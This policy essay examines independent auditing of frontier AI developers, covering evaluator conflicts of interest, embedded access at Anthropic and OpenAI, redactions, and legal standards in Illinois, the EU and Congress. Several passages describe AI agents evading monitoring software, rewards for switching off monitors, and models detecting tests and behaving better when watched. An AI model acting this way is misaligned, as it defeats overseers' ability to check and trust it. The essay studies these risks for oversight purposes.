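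| Rotation | One client can supply decades of fees, and the two sides grow friendly | Leniency can still attract other clients | Each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems |
| Cooling-off periods | Evaluators may hope for a job, or judge their former colleagues | The evaluator still wants its contract renewed | The loss of scarce specialists |
| Repeat checks | Careless or false findings go unnoticed | Honest disagreements remain | A second team with the same access |

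Developers could easily afford a levy. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year. For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute has annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and legislators could allow the state to collect audit fees from the same companies. But a levy does little good if the developer still picks the evaluator, because the evaluator would have the same reason to please the developer.

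Assigning evaluators is cheaper and deals with the main problem more directly. But it shifts power to whoever makes the choice, and an official could favour a friendly firm or avoid one that had embarrassed the government. A lottery like Gujarat's prevents that if the list of entrants is fair. Developers would need a way to object to an evaluator that also works for a competitor, as they already can with the European Commission's experts.

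Rotation reduces how much an auditor loses by filing an adverse report, but it may not be enough to prevent false ones. If the auditor in the earlier example could serve each client for only three years, then after the first year it could expect 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 more years if the client is happy and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 if it isn't. An adverse report would then cost the auditor $192,000 instead of $1.6 million. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale, probably because a reputation for leniency won them other clients.

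Rotation is also expensive. When the US General Accounting Office (2003) asked large accounting firms about compulsory rotation, nearly all expected the first year of a new audit to cost over 20% more than later years. The firms had an interest in opposing rotation, but learning a new client's business does cost money. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the US securities regulator had supported compulsory rotation, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act does require firms to change the partner in charge of an audit every five years, which costs less.

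Cooling-off periods cost little money but can exclude many qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Barring anyone who had worked for a developer in the previous two years would exclude some of the best of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has no such ties. A waiting period before auditors can join a client would not exclude anyone from auditing, though it might deter some specialists.

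Other payers have their own interests. Insurers want to know the true risk, but only up to the amount they cover. Charities already fund much of the field and have no contract to lose when a report is harsh, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes close financial and personal ties between evaluators, their donors and the AI industry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. A donor's views might influence which risks an evaluator studies. An evaluator funded by a charity also still needs the developer's permission to access its systems.

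Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026, but did not recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence. New York could produce some if it passes its verification bills, which would give it a list of accredited verifiers from 2029. The state could assign these verifiers by lottery to half of the large developers, at a fixed fee, and have a second team re-check part of every verifier's work. It could then see whether verifiers reported more problems when the developer had not chosen them, though with so few companies the results would be suggestive at best.

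## What evaluators may see and who controls what they publish

Even an evaluator with no financial reason to please the developer can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little, or reach the right one but be unable to publish the reasons. In November 2026, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR published findings that partly contradicted the company's risk report. Anthropic allowed publication but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

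### From black-box testing to internal use

Suppose a developer claims that its new coding agent never tries to evade the software that monitors it. With black-box access, an evaluator can set tasks in which evading the monitor would help the agent, and see whether it tries. These tests show whether the agent misbehaves in situations the evaluator has thought of.

An agent may get a clean result only because it recognised the test. To find out, the evaluator has to examine the model's internal workings, or at least read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers have begun to grant such access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it for their most capable internal models in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR (2026) received it again in June to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

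Even with the chain of thought, evaluators can't tell whether the developer accidentally taught the agent to evade monitors. If some training tasks gave full reward to an agent that finished sooner by switching off its monitor, the evidence is in the training records. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence before it continues, including that training created no such incentive.

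Evaluators need to interview staff to get information that is missing from the records. A log may show that an alert about the agent went unanswered for a week, but an evaluator would have to ask the staff on duty whether they judged it harmless, never saw it or had orders to ignore it. Staff can be mistaken or guarded, so interviews are most useful when the evaluator can compare them with the records.

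The last step is access to the company's own use of the model. No test can show whether the agent has already tried to evade a monitor while doing real work for the developer's engineers, because that is a question about past events. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and wants this access for itself, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

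### Assurance levels and the AEF-1 standard

An evaluator could have every kind of access and still see only the records that the company chose to show. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the result. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system.
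- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the result.

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and called for research and pilots to make them so. One difficulty at the top levels is that an auditor would have to account for how all of a developer's chips had been used to be sure that the developer had not hidden a training run.

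The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is far less ambitious. It sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of an outside evaluation, including rules on payment and financial ties. It also gives evaluators a common way to report the conditions they worked under, which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to use in its report on OpenAI. Readers could then see whether an evaluation met the minimum conditions, but meeting them would not qualify an audit as AAL-2.

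### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access.

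OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ in ways that matter to readers of the eventual reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
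| Scope | Employee-like access for assessing risk | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Power to block publication | None over the report | OpenAI can block facts learned only from staff | OpenAI can block results on models it uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
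| Disclosure of limits | METR may say whether its findings depended on redacted material | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

Anthropic has no veto over what its evaluators publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). OpenAI has also loosened its control. In June, its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Its agreements with Transluce and Apollo, made public five months later, leave the conclusions to the evaluators. No law required either company to make these changes.

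OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication, which may be reasonable while it fixes a weakness. For Anthropic, the only example is METR's November assessment, which came out a week after the work ended.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish any results about it. This is the most serious restriction, because internal models are the main reason for putting evaluators inside a company. If Transluce found an internal agent behaving as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell the company and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

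Apollo's rule on conversations is easier to defend. Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI when an employee speaks carelessly or is misunderstood. It also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish from interviews, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

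In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right.

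Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Within three weeks, one of the evaluators also complained. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

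Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) listed four areas for the work: training, testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model's subversive reasoning. OpenAI divided the assessment into two stages, so the dispute may partly be about what belongs in the first. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the narrower reading could leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models act against users. Apollo can complain in public, which has some value, but because the agreement is voluntary, no regulator or court can order OpenAI to provide the access Apollo thought it had been promised.

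### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most informative test of voluntary access so far. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. If each model helps build the next, dangerous abilities could arrive before the company or a regulator is prepared for them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. The work began two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI within Anthropic. It did not ask to try the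 unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The interviews complicated that estimate, because one researcher said AI let people try experiments they used to skip, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

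Anthropic's public risk report in August was more reassuring than the private version, which METR also read. The public report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

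METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only partly contradicted Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Nobody could have made this criticism through a public interface, because it required comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private writing and with data on unreleased models. Anthropic then let METR publish the disagreement. Outside review had changed the company's text before. After reviewing the same part of the February risk report, METR (2026) issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along similar lines. These are achievements for voluntary access, and no public authority had published anything comparable about the inside of a frontier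 developer by that time.

The redactions are the main counterevidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader power than the one it announced in October, which covered certain sensitive findings. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence that were missing, including estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, forecasts for future models and details of the bottlenecks that might slow progress.

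The evidence that remained public doesn't settle how much progress has sped up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as a doubling of speed in a year. METR's main published calculation, which uses an index that combines many benchmarks, gives a factor of 1.9. But other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. A year now brings about 13 months of progress at the old rate if the factor is 1.1, and almost three years if it is 2.9. METR relied partly on evidence that readers can't see to settle on "about twice", and its team was not unanimous, so readers have to take the majority's judgement largely on trust.

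Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. It could decline individual requests, and partway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the company was not suppressing a bad result. Still, an auditor with a legal right to the figures could have finished the check. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, which is the same kind of pressure that a fee creates. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

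The episode was a fairly mild test of Anthropic's tolerance, because its chief executive had already named the acceleration as his leading concern in September, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A company would find it harder to publish a finding that its safeguards had failed or that its managers had misled the public, and no such finding has yet publicly tested voluntary access.

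### The case for secrecy

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Helping others go faster is also a safety concern, because if AI development is moving too quickly, publishing the fastest company's methods could make the problem worse.

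Every evaluator is also another place where secrets could be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. A small nonprofit that holds several developers' secrets will attract better-equipped attackers than these.

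Security justifies controlling where evaluators work, but not limiting what they may learn. A developer can keep the material on its own premises and computers, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, so that the evaluator has no copy to lose. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could read and summarize material that is too sensitive even for that. This needs caution, because the auditor would have to trust the system, and somebody would have to check that the developer had not influenced it.

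These measures protect secrets during the evaluation but don't help the public judge the result, a limit that Brundage and colleagues accept. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that confidential audits are ready to assess the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. If experts have to rely on judgement, other experts need to see the evidence to challenge their conclusions.

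The two positions can be partly reconciled, because confidential audits suit some questions better than others. They work well for factual questions, such as whether a developer ran a promised test, because competent auditors should reach the same answer. They work less well for questions like the one METR studied, where people who had seen the same data disagreed. The more an evaluation depends on judgement, the stronger the case for publishing the evidence, or at least letting a second group of experts read it.

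### Who sees the full text under the laws

A developer's worry about competitors does not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator, because the regulator does not compete with the developer. The laws differ a good deal on this point.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring software missed a tenth of the AI agents working inside the company for three weeks, because of a weakness that an attacker could still exploit. Few people would want the technical details published, but the public should probably learn that the failure happened, and officials should learn how it happened.

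In Illinois, the state would receive only the redacted copy that the developer prepares for its own website, so the officials enforcing the law would start with no more evidence than the public has. They could presumably demand the rest in an investigation, but they would first have to suspect that something important was missing.

The New York bills handle redactions better, because officials could ask for the unredacted report. The verifier, who would know what the developer had redacted, would also say whether the developer was entitled to redact it. In Illinois, the company that makes a redaction is the one that explains it.

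Under the FRONTIER bill in Congress, a licensed evaluator would report to a very large developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not soften a finding about its monitoring before the government read it. Officials could also ask for the evidence behind the report. To judge whether the developer's risks were acceptable, the evaluator would need access to the developer's models, records and staff, and to its internal use of the models.

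The European Code of Practice is more specific about model access. Under it, evaluators should get raw chains of thought, data on the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. Signatories give the AI Office their own report on each model, with no redactions except those required by national security law. They include the evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The public may see only a summary, from which the developer can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or expose commercial secrets. The monitoring failure could therefore remain unknown outside the company and the AI Office. If the office suspected that a report was incomplete, the Commission could use its power to compel access.

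Voluntary agreements can include a weaker version of the same safeguard. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions. Board members can put pressure on managers quickly, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards receive full audit reports. They also recommend that some full reports go to regulators, because a board is part of the organisation under review.

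METR's full findings on Anthropic have no such route to a regulator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but urged Congress to subpoena the company for the rest. Subpoenas are slow, and Illinois could avoid the need for one by having auditors send the full report directly to the attorney general and exempting it from public-records requests. Officials could then compare it with the published version and check each redaction against the developer's stated reason.

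## What an evaluation should be judged against

An evaluator with full access and the freedom to publish still needs a standard to judge the developer against, usually the developer's own frontier AI framework. An evaluator can check whether the developer followed its framework (compliance) or judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent disasters (adequacy). Illinois requires only the compliance check. The FRONTIER bill in Congress would add a judgement of adequacy for the largest developers, but evaluators would struggle to judge adequacy with current tests and standards.

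### How a company can keep a weak promise

Suppose a company promises in its framework to ask each new model 100 multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses, and to delay the release if the model gets more than 95 right. The newest model gets 91, and the company releases it on schedule. An auditor checks the records, finds that staff ran the test as described, and reports full compliance.

The auditor's report is accurate, but the framework is weak. A model that answers 91 of the questions correctly may already know enough to help an amateur, and a quiz can't show whether the model could guide someone through months of laboratory work. The company also chose the limit of 95 itself and never explained why.

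If an audit checks only whether a developer kept its own promises, a more careful company can get a worse report. A company that promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists before every release, and once stops after three, might have a material deviation reported by its auditor. A competitor that promised less testing and did all of it would not. If customers read these reports as safety grades, developers will have a reason to promise less.

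Vague promises cause a different problem because an auditor can't meaningfully check them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the kind of line that appears in several developers' frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer could keep that promise without ever consulting anyone.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares checking compliance and judging adequacy to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument is laborious. Adequacy is harder to judge, but the comparison makes compliance sound easier to check than it is. An auditor might need weeks to establish that a monitoring system ran as promised.

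A compliance audit can still catch a company that quietly drops a safety test to meet a launch date. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, under which companies disclose the facts and investors judge for themselves. But an investor who misjudges a company loses her own money, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who never chose to use the model.

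### Where the laws stand

| Law or bill | Who checks compliance | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly auditor | Only the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with the AI Office able to question it | The developer, with the AI Office able to question it |
| FRONTIER bill, large developers | A yearly auditor | The developer, within minimum requirements set by an official |
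| FRONTIER bill, very large developers | A yearly auditor | A licensed evaluator, using a test in the bill |

In Illinois, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, but the act sets no minimum level for any of them. One subject is how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model. An auditor can check that managers held the review they promised, but doesn't have to say whether they reached a sensible conclusion. The act also requires auditors to recommend improvements, but only to the developer's compliance.

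Another of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a developer commits to a standard, the auditor can check whether the developer followed it. A good technical standard could therefore make Illinois audits stricter without a change in the law, although the act doesn't specify which standards count.

Developers that sign the European Code of Practice must also consider adequacy. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they review their frameworks at least once a year to see whether the procedures work and whether staff followed them. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that has not yet been reached, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. Developers write and apply these criteria themselves, but must justify them and give the AI Office an unredacted copy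 of the framework. An official could therefore object to the unexplained limit of 95 in the example above.

### What the FRONTIER bill counts as acceptable

Under the FRONTIER bill, a licensed evaluator, or IVO, would assess whether a very large developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this definition the benchmark for an IVO's assessment.

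On the simplest reading, the evaluator multiplies the damage from a possible catastrophe by its probability and compares the result with the benefits. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $1 trillion in damage. The model passes if the chance of that catastrophe is below 2%, because 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion. If two competent evaluators put the chance at 0.5% and 4%, they will calculate expected damage of $5 billion and $40 billion, so the first will pass the model and the second will fail it.

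The benefits are also hard to estimate. An IVO would probably employ specialists in weapons, hacking and company controls rather than economic forecasters. The developer would have the best data but would gain from a high estimate. The definition doesn't specify what to compare the model with. If a competitor already sells a model that is nearly as good, the new one might add only $1 billion in benefits, and the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe would fall from 2% to 0.1%.

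The comparison is also lopsided, because the definition includes any benefit but only catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that enabled a million small frauds could therefore pass easily.

A very useful model could also pass even if its developer had ignored a cheap safeguard. Suppose the $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected damage is $10 billion, and the model's benefits are $20 billion. A $50 million monitoring system would halve the chance of catastrophe and prevent $5 billion of damage on average, but the model would pass without it because its benefits already exceed the expected damage. Congress could correct this by also requiring any safeguard that clearly costs less than the harm it would prevent.

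Supporters prefer a broad goal because detailed rules go out of date. Fathom praises the bill because it sets one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and holds developers and verifiers to it. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them.

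A market of competing independent verification organisations (IVOs) needs a goal that officials can measure. Officials can't observe whether a model's benefits outweighed the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. IVOs could therefore compete by offering developers optimistic estimates, and an official who wanted to revoke an IVO's licence for this would have to show that its estimate was wrong.

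### Who should decide how much risk to accept

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill lets developers weigh the risks and benefits of releasing a dangerous model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. ARI is right that developers would make the initial decision. An IVO could report that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, and the developer would have to respond in writing, but the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close part of this gap.

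If an IVO thought a catastrophic risk was imminent, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. But a 3% chance of disaster spread over several years might outweigh a model's benefits without counting as imminent, and the developer could then probably go ahead.

IVOs are well placed to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide whether a 1% chance of disaster is worth taking for a large benefit. A biologist's opinion on that question deserves no more weight than that of anyone else who might be harmed. The developer has an obvious interest in the answer and would also choose the IVO.

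Officials could settle more of this in advance. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, through a procedure that lets the public comment on draft rules. Those rules could specify which benefits to count and how to treat uncertainty. For example, they could require evaluators to use the upper end of their estimated range. In the earlier case, an evaluator who thought the chance was between 0.5% and 4% would then have to fail the model.

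An administration keen on economic growth might write lenient rules, but people could read and argue about them. That is difficult when the real limit on risk is in an evaluator's confidential working papers.

### What present tests can miss

To judge adequacy, an evaluator has to know what a model can do, but a low score may only reflect a poor test. Better prompts, extra tools and more attempts can reveal abilities that a simple test misses. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of a set of hacking problems on any one try. A tester who allows one try per problem will measure a success rate of about 10%. An attacker who can make 20 independent tries at one problem has about an 88% chance of solving it, because the chance of failing every time is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

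Rare failures are easy to miss as well. If an agent attacks another computer system in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a test of 300 tasks will show no attacks 97% of the time. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would make about 100 attacks a day.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI found that some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and misbehaved less often when they did. By 2026 public institutes and outside evaluators were reporting that newer models could more often distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how such a model will behave in real use.

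These problems complicate King's suggestion that high benchmark scores, as well as high training compute, should make a model subject to the law. A developer close to the limit would benefit from a low score and could get one by putting little effort into the test.

The European Code requires safety margins to allow for this. If a developer's limit is a 50% success rate on hacking tasks and its model scores 42%, adding a ten-point margin for weak testing would put the model over the limit. With a five-point margin it would pass, so the choice of margin can matter as much as the test.

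Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding that an agent is safe as long as it has no internet access would lapse when the developer connected the agent to the web.

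The paper recommends periodic in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, fresh reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The laws match this advice to different degrees. Signatories to the European Code must repeat their risk assessment when their reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold, and the FRONTIER bill would let officials order a new assessment after a substantial change to a model. Illinois has only a yearly audit, which is better for checking who has the authority to stop a release than for checking claims about the latest model.

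The tests' weakness is a stronger argument against a legal pass mark than against compulsory evaluation. An evaluator can usefully report that 200 hours of work with certain tools found no dangerous ability. But if a law treated that result as proof of safety, developers would have a reason to hire less thorough testers.

### The state of technical standards

A technical standard could settle some disputes by specifying how to run a test and report the result. In the European Union, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each one against the AI Act and, if satisfied, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, authorities presume that a company that follows it meets the legal duties it covers.

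This work has run late. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and gained legal effect on October 14 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). By then the AI Act had been in force for more than two years.

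EN 18286 changes little for frontier models, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that the standard "changes everything". It covers quality management for makers of high-risk AI systems such as hiring software, meaning their procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining those systems. Evaluators will need other methods to find out whether a general-purpose model could help build a weapon.

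The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 also concerns management. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, explains that existing standards do not match the AI Act's quality management duties as written. For instance, it lists nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to the compliance strategy the act requires. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore still have to do more to comply with the act.

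In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and its testing centre, CAISI, is developing ways to evaluate advanced models. King wants CAISI to supply methods that everyone can use, and other officials to handle licensing and enforcement. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029. The sponsors left that funding out of their summary of the new version, although IVOs would need shared methods that CAISI could develop.

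### Whether mandates have to wait for standards

Trade groups opposed the Illinois audit as premature. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this argument weak, partly because the center expects the law to encourage people to develop the missing expertise and standards.

Europe's experience partly supports both sides. BSI describes EN 18286 as "regulation-born", and its structure follows the article of the AI Act that it supports, so the law did lead to a standard, but not in time. On July 8, legislators adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, partly because standards were late. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard four days later.

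Illinois depends less than Europe on new standards, because its auditors will compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework. European companies needed to know in detail what their products and procedures had to achieve. The lack of standards is therefore a poor reason to delay compliance audits in Illinois, though it weighs against legally defining safety as a particular test score.

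The FRONTIER bill would put more pressure on rule-writers by giving the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for both frameworks and assessments. Officials could probably meet the deadline because a regulation can be more general than a technical standard, but their first rules on adequacy would likely leave the hardest questions to the IVOs.

Early audits could show which promises an outsider can check. The NYU centre wants the Illinois agency to publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and it wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. Guidance is a sensible start because officials can revise it as methods improve.

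The main danger of starting audits early is that the first auditors' habits become the accepted method. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits turning into a "checkbox exercise". Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards and best practices, so firms that do shallow work in 2028 could later cite their own reports as evidence of what is generally accepted. The state would influence those habits more if it published its guidance before the first audits.

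## What happened where outside audits were already compulsory

New York City has required yearly outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The European Union requires outside audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in late 2024. Both requirements took effect before auditors had agreed on how to do the work, as the Illinois requirement probably will in 2028. In New York, few audits appeared, and the city did little to check them. In Europe, the platforms produced thousands of pages of reports, but their auditors were most cautious about the most serious risks.

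### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores CVs, to screen people for jobs or promotions. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The employer must have the tool independently audited each year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

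The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate (the share of its candidates that the tool advances to the next stage) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Auditors must report these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The example below uses invented figures for 400 candidates.

| Group | Candidates | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
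|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 48 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 100 | 48 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

Women have a selection rate of 42% and men 49%, a ratio of 0.86. The ratio between Black and white candidates is also 0.86. Only the figures broken down by both race and sex show how low the selection rate is for Black women.

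US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that an employer may be discriminating and that someone should investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can use a tool that scores 0.4 without breaking this law, as long as the employer publishes the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool treats older and disabled candidates fairly or whether it picks good workers, so software that chose people at random would score close to 1.

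### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for the required documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

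The employers with no audit on their websites may still have been following the law. Under the city's rules, a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on weights that job seekers can't see. An employer that gives the software's score 60% of the weight in its decision needs an audit, but one that gives the score 40% and an interview 60% does not.

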